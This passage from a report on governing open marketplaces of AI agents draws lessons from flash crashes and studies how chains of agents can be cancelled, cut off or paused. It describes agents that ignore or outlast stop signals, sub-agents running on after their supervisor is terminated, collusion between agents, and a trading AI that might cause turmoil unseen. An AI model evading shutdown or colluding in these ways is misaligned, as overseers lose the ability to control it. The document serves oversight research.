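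Neither protocol controls who can join a registry. When the official MCP registry opened in September 2025, it checked that publishers controlled the account or web domain in a tool's name. Its maintainers removed spam and malware but left security scanning to others. Model Context Protocol's *2026 MCP Roadmap* (2026) proposed a standard file that describes what a server does and that a registry could read without connecting to the server. A working group was still developing the standard in August.

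Better vetting would have kept out many of the malicious add-ons that Koi Security found on ClawHub. But the translation tool would probably have passed, because it did what it advertised. Removing a tool from a registry also doesn't disconnect agents that already have its address.

### How five protocols score on governance

In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) scored five protocols on six functions that let a community of agents govern itself: admitting and removing members, structured debate, voting, recording dissent, escalating decisions to a human, and keeping an audit trail. A protocol earned two points for each function it fully supported, one for partial support and none if the function was absent.

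None of the five protocols scored more than 2 out of 12. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol and ERC-8004, a draft standard for keeping records about agents on the Ethereum blockchain, each scored 2. MCP and A2A each scored 1, and the Agent Network Protocol, which routes messages between agents, scored 0. Every point was for partial support, and no protocol supported voting, recorded dissent or human escalation.

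A2A's zero for human escalation seems harsh. Kang and Diponegoro define human escalation as a mechanism for reaching a human and conditions for using it. A2A's pause for authorisation provides the mechanism without the conditions, which arguably deserves a partial mark. MCP received its only point for its audit trail, based partly on its sessions, which the July revision removed after the analysis. Neither correction would change the overall conclusion.

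A bigger limitation is that all six functions concern collective decisions, such as whether a proposed computer system meets a company's security rules, and none of them detects what a group can do. Even under a protocol with a perfect score, the agents in the dishwasher purchase could debate translating the contract, vote for it unanimously, record the vote accurately and still leak the prices. Some of the functions would help once somebody had noticed the danger, because the group could use them to expel the translation tool or refer the decision to a person.

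Kang and Diponegoro conclude that governance needs a separate layer above the existing protocols. Developers could build parts of it as A2A extensions, though nobody had proposed one by June 2026. MCP is a poorer fit because every agent would have to be both client and server. A blockchain is too slow and expensive for live debate. They think extensions could narrow the gap significantly within 6 to 12 months.

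### Owners, reputations, deposits and signed tools

An identifier tied to a legal owner would give an investigator someone to contact. It would also help a monitor distinguish a hundred independent agents from a hundred agents with one owner. Another IETF draft proposes a credential for each agent and a public log of the credentials issued. Log entries cannot be erased, which makes a fraudulent credential easier to discover. An owner could still commit fraud by registering a shell company or stealing another firm's key. The organisation that issues credentials could also be captured, for example by a large platform that uses it to exclude competitors.

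Permanent identifiers also reduce privacy. IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026) points out that an agent that presents the same card everywhere can be tracked from one setting to another. It proposes instead a card that reveals only selected details to each client. This would protect companies' trade relationships but could make it harder for a monitor to draw the interaction graph.

*Reputation records* would help agents choose between strangers. ERC-8004 has one registry for identities, another for signed ratings from clients, and a third where independent validators record whether they could confirm an agent's work. The records are on a blockchain, so nobody can secretly rewrite an old rating, but the rating may have been false when it was recorded. Suppose a broker has 20 honest ratings averaging 60 out of 100. If its owner sets up 80 fake clients that each give it 100, the average rises to 92.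 Requiring a payment with each rating wouldn't help much if the money returns to the same owner, as it may have done in many of the x402 payments described earlier.

An owner could also earn a good reputation honestly and then sell the agent or change its model. Ratings measure whether customers liked the service, and they are weak evidence of what an agent makes possible in a group, so even the translation tool might have excellent ratings.

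A *staked deposit* is money that an agent's owner puts up and loses if the agent breaks the rules. If an agent could gain $500 by selling a contract and has a 10% chance of being caught, the deposit must exceed $5,000 to make the sale unprofitable on average. Large deposits would exclude small honest firms, while a rich attacker could treat them as a business expense. Someone must also decide when an owner forfeits the money, and that judge could be bribed or deceived by false complaints. In the contract leak, it isn't clear that any agent broke a rule, so there might be no grounds for taking a deposit.

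*Signed tools* would let a client confirm who published a tool and detect changes made after a company approved it. The signature wouldn't show that the tool was safe, since a dishonest publisher can sign a harmful one. When a tool runs on its owner's server, a signed description doesn't prove which program is running. That is a serious weakness now that so many MCP servers are hosted services.

### Should protocols carry safety duties?

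One view is that a protocol should stay a neutral carrier. The internet's early designers similarly kept the network simple and left most checks to the computers at either end. The companies involved can judge whether a contract is confidential or a translation is appropriate, which a protocol can't do. A2A follows this approach by keeping each agent's workings private and letting each agent define its own limits on access. Xiong and colleagues likewise regard MCP as necessary for interoperability but not a complete system of governance, and recommend explicit controls in the software that hosts the agent.

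Compulsory safety features would also be slow to spread. A2A 1.0 broke compatibility with software written for the previous version, and Ghumare reports that the JavaScript developer kit took four months to support the new one. If most organisations can't yet publish a readable Agent Card, they may also struggle to comply with a complicated safety rule. Firms that found the standard too demanding could use another one.

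The case for putting safety duties in the protocol is that some protections, such as traces and confidentiality labels, work only if everyone takes part. No operator can impose such rules in an open marketplace, so the shared protocol may be the only place to put them. IETF's *agent-trust-auth-framework* (2026) concludes that the protocol carrying messages between agents from different organisations can't establish identity, delegation and a reliable audit trail on its own. Kang and Diponegoro also cite an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which public governance rules cut collusion between AI agents from 50% to 5.6%. This is good evidence that shared rules can change agents' behaviour, but the rules don't have to be part of MCP or A2A to work.

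A2A extensions offer a compromise. Google's *A2A Extensions* explains that anyone can define and publish one, and that an agent can require clients to support it. A large buyer or marketplace could refuse to deal with agents that don't forward traces and labels. Web browsers did something similar when they began rejecting security certificates missing from public logs, which made logging effectively compulsory without changing the web's basic protocol.

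This route seems the most promising, but it depends on a few powerful companies choosing to insist on it. A requirement also applies only to an agent's direct clients, unless the extension makes them impose it on the next agent too. Even then, as AGNTCY notes, an agent should treat extension data from outsiders as untrusted. For example, a message may falsely claim that a document is safe to publish.

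### Who sets the standards

Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block were the founding contributors to the Linux Foundation body that hosts both protocols, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025). Each project's maintainers still make its technical decisions. The foundation has working groups on agent identity, permissions, tracing and security, which could produce shared rules for both protocols.

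MCP's maintainers have decided to publish a new version every March and September. They plan to release the next one on 30 March 2027, and proposals for it must be final about two and a half months earlier. A safety rule that misses the deadline will wait until September, unless its supporters publish it as an optional extension. The maintainers' five priority areas include agent identity and security, but not detecting what groups of agents can do together.

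A2A's *Extension and Protocol Binding Governance* sets out a formal process for promoting extensions from experimental to official status. Companies can also publish extensions without the project's approval. The IETF's drafts on agent identity are proposals, not standards.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led standards and open-source protocols and promotes research on agent security and identity. The launch set out a programme of work rather than binding rules, and private companies can generally choose whether to follow NIST's standards unless a law or contract requires them to.

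## What do flash crashes teach about markets of automated agents?

Stock and futures exchanges have let programs with different owners trade with one another for decades. This trading sometimes causes a *flash crash*, a steep fall in prices that takes minutes and then mostly reverses, often with no news to explain it. A crash can result from the way participants' trading rules interact, even when each rule is sensible on its own. Regulators have investigated these crashes closely and written rules that make specific parties responsible for preventing or stopping future ones. Finance has therefore been trying to control groups of automated agents with no single owner for much longer than the AI field has.

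### Two booksellers and a book about flies

In April 2011, two sellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology textbook. The biologist Eisen worked out why by watching the prices change (*Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*). Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

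On the first day profnath was asking $1,730,045.91 and bordeebook $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. Applying the two multipliers in turn gives the next few rounds:

| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1,730,046 | $2,198,178 |
| 1 | $2,194,441 | $2,788,233 |
| 2 | $2,783,493 | $3,536,675 |
| 3 | $3,530,663 | $4,486,021 |

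Eisen saw bordeebook's price reach $3,536,675.57, within a dollar of the calculated figure for round 2. Each full round multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so prices rose about 27% per round and doubled in three rounds. Any two rules of this kind will keep raising prices if the product of their multipliers is greater than one.

The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed, and bordeebook's software lowered its price to $134.97 in response. If the spiral had started from about that level, it would have taken 51 rounds to reach the peak, or about seven weeks at one round a day.

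Both rules made commercial sense. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it had to charge more than profnath. Testing either rule against a competitor with a fixed price would have revealed no problem, because the price would have moved once and stopped. Either seller could have ended the spiral on its own by setting a maximum price in its program.

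Nobody bought the book, so the mistake cost very little. On a financial exchange, the trades go through.

### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May 2010

The best-known flash crash, on 6 May 2010, began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The E-mini trades on a single electronic platform run by the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The US regulators of futures and shares, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash and released joint findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the main account. All times below are US Eastern.

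At 2:32 p.m., on a day when markets were already nervous, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, so it sold more as trading volume rose. The company sold the contracts in about twenty minutes, though according to the joint report it had once taken more than five hours to sell that many.

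High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and rarely hold much for long, were among the first buyers. Other firms bought E-minis and immediately sold the matching shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. At about 2:41, the high-frequency traders began selling what they had bought, largely to one another. According to the joint report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, nearly half of all trading, but their net purchases were only about 200 contracts. The selling program responded to total volume, which included repeated trades of the same contracts. It therefore sold faster as buyers were running out, even though heavy trading normally means there are plenty of them.

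By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. Duffy (2010), the head of the exchange's parent company, told the US Senate that several traders sold a combined 1,100 contracts, and the index future fell 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second. The gap between the best buy and sell prices, usually a quarter of a point, briefly reached 6.5 points.

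An automatic safeguard against cascades of sales then paused trading for five seconds. Many investors leave *stop orders*, instructions to sell if the price falls to a given level, and each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next order. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that the exchange's software paused the market when such a cascade would have moved the E-mini more than six points. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but not trade. The exchange then held an auction to find a new starting price. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price stabilised and soon began to rise.

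Individual shares kept falling because they trade on many exchanges and the pause applied to only one product on one exchange. The New York Stock Exchange had its own rule for slowing trade in a share, but according to CME Group, orders for the slowed shares went to other exchanges, where there could be even fewer buyers. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the futures market had turned. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its earlier level. The exchanges later cancelled trades that were more than 60% off, so a sale at a 59% discount still stood.

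### An argument that outlasted the crash

According to the joint report, the big automated sale triggered the crash. Many people blamed high-frequency traders, and Kirilenko and colleagues tested that claim with records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, including the account that made each trade. They sorted the accounts into types by how they had traded on the earlier days, then compared each type's holdings with the price, second by second.

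High-frequency traders behaved much the same while prices were falling as on ordinary days, but slower traditional market makers, who earn a margin by standing ready to buy and sell, changed their behaviour. Together the two groups never held more than about 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. While prices fell, longer-term sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than longer-term buyers bought, and prices had to drop a long way before anyone would buy the excess.

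The high-frequency traders therefore seem not to have started the crash, but they did little to cushion it. They also tended to trade just ahead of price changes, at the expense of slower firms. On the earlier days they made 34% of purchases that accepted a standing offer to sell, but 58% of such purchases immediately before the price rose. These traders were the market's most active, and they carried on as usual during the crash, so a monitor looking for changes in their behavior on 6 May would have found very little. Methods for detecting changes in individual AI agents have the same weakness.

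In *The Flash Crash* (2019), Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on the links between markets. Normally, when the E-mini becomes cheap compared with the shares it tracks, traders buy the future and sell the shares, which brings the two prices back together. They found suggestive evidence that this trading broke down, which left the large seller relying on buyers in only one market. According to an INSEAD Knowledge account of the research, prices for the same shares on different exchanges also drifted apart just before the crash, and the shares affected first were the first to crash.

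That could make price gaps an early warning, though one crash is thin evidence. Another proposed signal is a measure of one-sided trading. Easley and colleagues reported that it was abnormally high in the hours before the crash, but Andersen and Bondarenko later argued that it predicted poorly and peaked only after the crash.

In 2015 the US government offered a different explanation when it charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from a house near Heathrow Airport, with *spoofing*, which means placing orders one intends to cancel to mislead others about supply or demand. Sarao's program placed four to six very large sell orders a few steps above the current price and kept moving them so that they would not be filled. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that on 6 May 2010 the program ran for more than four hours and changed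 its orders over 81,000 times. At their peak, they made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders. Sarao admitted contributing to the imbalance between sellers and buyers, pleaded guilty in a related criminal case, and had to pay more than $38 million.

It is hard to treat Sarao as the main cause because his program's orders disappeared at 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) re-examined the day millisecond by millisecond, and Fortune (2016) quotes its conclusion that it was "highly unlikely" that the spoofing could have caused the crash. That conclusion is compatible with the court's findings, since hours of false selling pressure could have helped to drive away buyers without setting off the collapse. The court's findings came from a settlement, so no trial tested them against evidence like the paper's.

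Researchers had nearly complete records of the flash crash, with an account number and time for every trade, yet they were still publishing rival explanations nine years later. Anyone investigating an incident in an open marketplace of AI agents would start with far less data.

### Knight Capital loses $460 million

The 2010 crash involved thousands of traders, but on 1 August 2012 a single firm, Knight Capital, disrupted the market by itself. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

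Knight's router took in customers' orders and split each one into smaller orders for the exchanges. It still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had once counted the shares bought and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and never retested the function. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace the function and gave the new code the same on-switch. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code, and nobody checked the work.

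When the market opened on 1 August, the switch turned on the new feature on seven servers and the old function on the eighth. Without its counter, the old function kept sending orders after a customer's order was complete. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million on the shares it had bought and sold by mistake.

Starting at about 8:01 that morning, before trading began, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named the old function in an error message, but Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts and people generally didn't read them. Senior staff then watched a huge position build up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the router. Knight also had no written emergency plan. At one point its engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started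 the old function on those too.

Knight owned every part of the problem and could have tested it, seen it and switched it off. Its failure is therefore a better parallel for OpenAI's experience before the Hugging Face breach, where staff also had a warning in time, than for an open marketplace. It also gives a rough idea of how much to expect from human oversight, since an unprepared team could not find the right switch in forty-five minutes, which is a long time for a computer.

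### Whom each rule made responsible

After 2010, regulators in the United States and Europe added controls at several points in the path of a trade and made a specific party responsible for each one.

| Control | Who must operate it | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade checks (US, from 2011) | The broker that gives access to the exchange | Blocks orders that look mistaken or exceed a credit limit | Covers only that broker's orders |
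| Price bands (US, from 2013) | The exchanges together | Stop trades far from the recent price, then pause the share | Need a reliable recent price |
| Market-wide breaker (US, revised 2013) | The exchanges together | Halts all shares after a fall of 7%, 13% or 20% | Traders know the thresholds |
| Kill function (EU, from 2018) | The trading firm, with the exchange as backup | Cancels all of a firm's open orders at once | Can't undo completed trades |
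| Consolidated audit trail (US, reporting by brokers from 2020) | Exchanges and brokers report, regulators analyse | Links orders across markets to those who placed them | Helps mainly after the event |

The brokers' duty is the most relevant to AI agents because it covers one company letting another company's software into a shared system. Before 2010, some brokers let customers use their exchange identifier to send orders without any check, a practice known as "naked" access. The broker was legally responsible for those trades but might not know they were happening. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it places 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

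The resulting Rule 15c3-5 requires the broker to have controls that check each order before it reaches the exchange. With narrow exceptions, these must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so the broker can't rely on customers' assurances that their software is safe. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. The rule is still in force, and FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, tells firms in its *Market Access Rule* guidance to verify that they can keep this control when they give clients direct access.

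The rule didn't prevent the Knight disaster, which happened about a year after the rule took effect. Knight had checks at earlier points but none at the router's exit, where comparing outgoing and incoming orders would have exposed the fault at once. But because the rule had already assigned the duty, the SEC didn't need to show that anyone had meant harm or argue about whose job it was. It charged Knight with inadequate controls, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty.

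In 2010, when one exchange slowed trading, orders moved to another that was still open. Price bands address this by applying to every US exchange. For a large company's share that has averaged $100 over the past five minutes, the band normally runs from $95 to $105, and no exchange may carry out a trade outside it. If the best price on offer stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the share's home exchange declares a five-minute pause, which all other exchanges must observe. CME Group (2010) had called for such limits to be uniform across shares and the futures based on them. The older market-wide circuit breaker didn't trigger in 2010 because shares fell about 9%, and at that time of day only a 20% fall would have halted trading. Regulators later lowered the thresholds.

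European rules put more responsibility on the firm that runs the algorithm. The firm must test its programs, watch them in real time and keep a kill function that can immediately cancel all its open orders on every exchange. A rehearsed kill function could have helped Knight at 9:31. The exchange must also be able to cancel a member's orders, for instance when the member's own systems have failed.

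The audit trail took longest. Daly's *The Telltale Trade* reviewed the joint report in 2010, when the trail was already a proposal, but brokers only began sending in data ten years after the crash. The delay is discouraging for anyone hoping for a similar record of what AI agents do, because trading was the easier case. The firms all had licences to lose, a regulator could compel them to report, and an order to buy shares is much simpler to describe than a task that agents have divided among themselves.

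### When the breakers made things worse

On 24 August 2015, US shares opened sharply lower after Asian markets fell overnight, and the price bands triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Dealers keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper. That morning, pauses in some shares made the baskets hard to value. Dealers protected themselves by offering less or withdrawing, so some funds fell 20% or more below the value of what they held. Those falls triggered further pauses, which removed more of the prices that dealers needed.

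Each pause followed the rules, and most would have been reasonable on their own, but together they interfered with the activity that normally corrects prices. The exchanges later changed how they reopen trading in a share after a pause.

China's experience was worse. On 4 January 2016 it introduced a breaker that stopped share trading for 15 minutes if the main index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. The index hit both thresholds on the first day. Three days later it hit them again, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator then suspended the breaker, which had lasted four trading days.

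The likely explanation is the *magnet effect*. An investor who sees the market down 5%, and knows that another 2% will close it until the next day, has a strong reason to sell now even if the price looks too low. When enough investors do this, they push the index to the threshold. The Chinese market was also falling for other reasons, so nobody can say how much the breaker added, but the index hit the second threshold strikingly soon after trading resumed.

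Breakers have also worked. The five-second pause in 2010 coincided with the end of the fall in futures, and the US market-wide breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, without a Chinese-style collapse. The 2010 pause differed from the Chinese breaker in design. It was short, few people expected it, and it ended in an auction that gave buyers a reason to come back. The Chinese breaker had two public thresholds close together, and the second left investors unable to sell. Hidden thresholds like those Tomašev and colleagues recommend for AI agents would weaken the magnet effect, but they would also reduce accountability, as already described.

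### How far the comparison holds

Markets of AI agents share features with financial markets that make flash crashes possible, including feedback and speed. Feedback occurs when each program's output becomes another's input, as it did for the booksellers. Their spiral may have taken weeks, so speed matters less for whether a loop forms than for whether a person can step in before it does damage.

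The remaining feature is similarity, which also contributed to the herding described earlier. Baronchelli cites *Artificial Hivemind*, which reports that even different language models give similar answers. If so, using models from different suppliers would give less protection than it appears to.

Some of the behaviour described earlier closely resembles these market failures. Anthropic's agents that flooded a job queue with 2.4 million requests had much in common with Knight's router, and a limit on each deployer's requests, enforced before they entered the queue, would probably have contained them. When false proofs spread through DeepMind's library, each accepted proof encouraged more, and a rule that stopped acceptances after an implausible burst of solved problems could have allowed time to respond. In both cases, a measurable count was rising quickly and one party controlled what was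 admitted.

The leaked supplier contract would be harder to stop than a flash crash, even if every control in the table had an equivalent for AI agents. An entrance check would pass each agent's request, because each was an ordinary piece of business with nothing mistaken or oversized in it. Price bands would not apply, because no price was involved. Someone could use a kill function once the translation tool had published the contract, but by then strangers could have copied it. The audit trail is the only control that would help, and it would do so only after the leak.

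The difficulties come from four differences. The first is that a share order has to pass through a broker and an exchange, which both need a license to operate and can lose it. Even that wasn't enough in 2010, when slowing trade on one exchange sent orders to others. Agents in an open marketplace don't have to go through a licensed intermediary, and nobody can order all the routes between them to close.

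Price is also a single number that everyone accepts as a measure of what is happening in a market. A regulator can write "5% from the five-minute average" and every exchange will calculate the same limit. None of the proposed signals for groups of agents, such as dense clusters in an interaction graph, is nearly as clearly defined or widely accepted. They would need a lot of testing before anyone could safely use them to trigger an automatic halt, since even the price-based circuit breakers misfired in 2015 and 2016.

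The exchanges cancelled thousands of trades after the 2010 crash, which put most of the money back, though not entirely fairly. Because trades can be reversed, it is reasonable to let the market run and repair the damage later. A payment between agents might also be reversible if a card company handles it, but nobody can undo the publication of a secret or the theft of a password, so controls have to prevent those harms.

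The most important difference is that a flash crash is an emergent behaviour, not an emergent capability. The crash on 6 May gave no trader a new ability. The market temporarily lost its ability to match buyers and sellers at sensible prices, and a pause helped because bargain hunters could profit from restoring it. A group of agents that has learned to break into computer systems will still be able to do so after a pause, and there is no equivalent of bargain hunters to correct it. A new capability may also be harder to notice than a crash, which anyone watching prices can see, because it may look like a series of jobs going unusually well.

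So we can learn little from the record of circuit breakers about whether anyone could detect or stop a dangerous capability in an open marketplace, but we can learn more about how to assign duties. Baronchelli points out that markets divide power among several institutions, and prefers this to a single ruler for all agents or a few platforms that each govern their own agents with nobody able to settle disputes between them. The brokers' rule is perhaps the part most worth borrowing, because it places the duty on whoever lets a stranger's software in and doesn't depend on knowing in advance what the software will do.

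### What financial authorities say about AI agents

Financial authorities have begun to consider AI agents, mostly as another source of risks they already know. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the UK financial system, warned that AI trading programs could lead firms to take similar positions and react alike in a crisis, making it worse. It also raised the less familiar possibility that a program with enough autonomy might learn that turmoil is profitable and try to cause it, without its managers intending or knowing it.

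In its 2026 annual oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warns brokers that an AI agent may act without a person's approval or exceed the authority its user meant to give, and that its many steps of reasoning can make a result hard to trace. FINRA suggests that firms consider tracking what agents do, restricting their access and deciding where a person must approve an action. The Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted in November 2025 on guidelines that would make the boards and senior managers of financial firms responsible for overseeing AI risks, including those from agents.

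In January 2026 the Treasury Committee of the UK Parliament criticised UK financial authorities for waiting to see what would happen, and urged them to run stress tests for a market shock driven by AI. Such a test would examine how the systems of many firms react to the same event, which is closer to testing a group than anything MCP or A2A requires.

Financial firms have reason to heed these warnings because they already answer to a supervisor. An AI agent that buys shares on a US exchange has to go through a broker, and Rule 15c3-5 requires the broker to check its orders whether a person, a simple program or a language model produced them. An agent that buys forty dishwashers for a café chain doesn't have to go through an intermediary that checks its orders.

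## How could a chain of independently run agents be stopped?

To stop a chain of agents, someone could cancel a task, cut off an agent's access to something it needs, or slow or pause a whole marketplace. Tools for cancelling tasks and cutting off access already exist. A single service can also slow or refuse the agents that use it, but nobody can slow or pause an open marketplace as a whole.

| Act | Who can do it today | Technical step | Speed | Status |
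|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel a task | The client that delegated it | A message naming the task | The message takes seconds, but the agent has no deadline for stopping | Exists, but depends on the agent's cooperation |
| Cut an agent's access | Whoever supplies its model, credentials, tools or payments | Refusing its requests | At the next permission check, which may be seconds or hours away | Exists, one supplier at a time |
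| Slow a market | An operator, within its own service | Lower request limits or higher fees | At the next request | Exists within one service, only proposed for a whole market |
| Pause a market | An owner or operator, within its own systems | Refusing every request | 35 seconds in one company's research systems | Exists under one owner, only proposed for a whole market |

### Cancelling a task

Suppose a manager at the café chain realises that the chain's agent has sent the supplier's contract to the freight broker, and wants everything to stop. The chain's software sends the broker's agent a cancel request with the task's identifier. The broker's agent tries to cancel the task and returns its new state. A2A doesn't guarantee success, because the work may have finished or reached a stage that the agent can't cancel. The chain can also request a list of tasks, but only those it has permission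 to see. The chain can't look up or cancel the task that the broker's agent gave to the customs agent.

*Airlock* (2026), which describes a prototype for containing groups of agents, notes that A2A has no command to cancel everything, so an operator has to list the tasks and cancel them one by one. Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel* documents a command, still in preview, that asks one agent to stop one task. According to Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for cancelling a task, a client should expect no more updates if the agent supports cancellation. But the end of the updates doesn't prove that the work has ended.

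Cancellation is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under the protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), a server that receives a cancellation message should stop the work and send no response. It may ignore the message if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished or can't cancel that kind of work. The client at first receives nothing whether the server complies or ignores the message.

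The software inside an agent can also fail to stop. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested the stop and timeout controls in six frameworks, the kits that developers use to build agents. In LangGraph.js, the control acknowledged the order to stop, but the action still took effect afterwards. In LlamaIndex Workflows, cancelling didn't reach a separate worker thread, which still completed its action. CrewAI reported a timeout only after the late work had finished. OpenAI's framework did better, because it cancelled some tools cleanly and rejected timeouts on tools it couldn't interrupt. A "cancelled" status is therefore good evidence that an agent received the request, but weaker evidence that it stopped.

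### A cancel message through five levels

Suppose a principal gives a task to three agents, each of which hires three more, and so on for five levels. The levels contain 3, 9, 27, 81 and 243 agents, or 363 in total. The principal then sends a message cancelling the task, and every agent that obeys the message stops and forwards it to any agents it hired.

If each hop works 95% of the time, the message has about a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of stopping an agent at the last level. About 188 of the 243 agents at that level would stop and 55 would carry on. Across all five levels, about 75 of the 363 agents would carry on.

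The result could be much worse than this average. There is a 14% chance that at least one of the three agents at the top ignores the message, and each one that does leaves all 81 last-level agents beneath it running. For fewer than one last-level agent to keep running on average, each hop would have to work more than 99.9% of the time.

If the failures were random, like lost messages, sending the message twice at each hop would leave only about 3 last-level agents running. Resending wouldn't help with agents that don't support cancellation. Contacting all 243 directly would leave about 12 running, because each message would cross only one hop, but nobody in an open marketplace has a list of them. Tomašev and colleagues recommend tracking every sub-process that an agent starts or delegates, so that an authorised overseer can interrupt them all. Reid and colleagues warn that sub-agents can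 keep running after someone terminates their supervisor, and recommend passing the stop signal on to them.

Delay makes the problem worse, because many agents can't stop in the middle of a step. Microsoft's AutoGen framework, for example, lets the current message and some tools finish before it stops, according to *Airlock*. If every agent checks for a cancel message only between steps, and a step takes two minutes, the message could take ten minutes to reach the last level. By then the agents there may have finished the work or passed work to other agents.

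### Cutting off access

Unlike cancellation, cutting off access doesn't need the agent's cooperation. A server can refuse an agent's next request however badly the agent's software behaves.

The main method is *credential revocation*, in which the issuer of a token declares it invalid. A server that checks with the issuer every time will refuse the agent at once, but one that relies on a saved answer, or on the expiry time written in the token, may keep accepting it. A token issued for an hour could therefore work for most of that hour after being revoked.

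Even instant revocation can come too late. Suppose the broker's agent has reserved space on a ship, and its confirmation is waiting in the shipping line's queue. The café chain cancels the task, revokes the broker's token and shuts down its own agent. All three steps succeed, but the shipping line still processes the confirmation and charges for the space, because neither action uses the token. Shutting down the broker's agent wouldn't remove the confirmation from the queue, and it would interrupt the agent's work for other customers.

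*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) analyses this kind of failure and proposes a protocol to prevent it. The issuer first retires the original authority, so that nobody can create new permissions from it. Each provider then adds a *fence*, which checks actions at the point where they take effect and rejects any that rely on the retired authority. The providers also account for every message in transit between them. The verdict is that the authority has no remaining effect, that some work is still live, or that nobody can tell, and a timeout never counts as success.

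In small tests of a prototype with no outside providers, runs that only cancelled the task or only retired the authority let a scheduled action go through late. Runs that also used fences rejected it. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that an endpoint with no reliable way to check or block its work can't support a positive verdict. A2A keeps agents opaque, so in an open marketplace the verdict would often be inconclusive.

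A simpler approach is to let permissions expire unless someone renews them. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running agents, doesn't let a delegated permission outlast the one it came from unless the delegated permission has independent authority. Suppose the principal in the five-level example has to renew its permission every ten minutes. If it stops renewing, all 363 agents lose the permission within ten minutes, without any message having to pass down the chain. This seems more promising than cancel messages. But the agents would keep any credentials they had obtained elsewhere, and a ten-minute network fault would also stop legitimate work.

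*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* also sets out what should happen after a revocation. The control software would mark every derived permission invalid, and the agents' software would stop new work and report any agents it couldn't reach. A person would step in if the process took longer than a declared limit. The report of unreachable agents would be especially useful because it would show where work may be continuing.

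A model provider can also cut off an agent by closing the deployer's account. This is probably the most powerful single step, because the agent can't plan without a model. However, any ordinary programs the agent has already started will keep running, and the deployer can switch to another provider or to a downloaded model that nobody can switch off remotely.

A *payment freeze* stops an agent from buying anything through one account or wallet. It doesn't recover money already spent, and the agent may have another wallet or use free services, such as the translation tool that leaked the contract. *Removal from a registry* has even less effect at first, since existing clients keep the agent's address and new ones may still find its card on the agent's own website.

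### Slowing or pausing a market

A *rate limit* caps the number of requests an agent can make in a given period. If a service cuts an agent from 100 requests a minute to 10, a job that needs 6,000 requests takes ten hours instead of one, which gives people time to investigate. But an owner who spreads the job over ten accounts gets the original speed back. Rate limits work well against floods of requests, but they wouldn't have prevented the contract leak, which took only one request to the translation tool.

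*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al., 2025) proposes automatic circuit breakers for a whole market of agents. Suggested triggers include a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an abnormal share of resources, and a surge in the creation of new tools. The lowest tier of response would raise transaction costs or impose rate limits on particular fast-moving agents or parts of the market, and the highest would pause all non-essential activity. The paper argues that such guardrails have to be in place beforehand because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, often too fast for people to supervise.

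A separate set of controls would respond to signs of growing capability, such as an agent creating many new agents or a sudden jump in success on benchmark tasks. These controls could quarantine the agents involved and limit their resources. In an emergency, they could disable whole classes of risky tools, such as those that let agents modify themselves.

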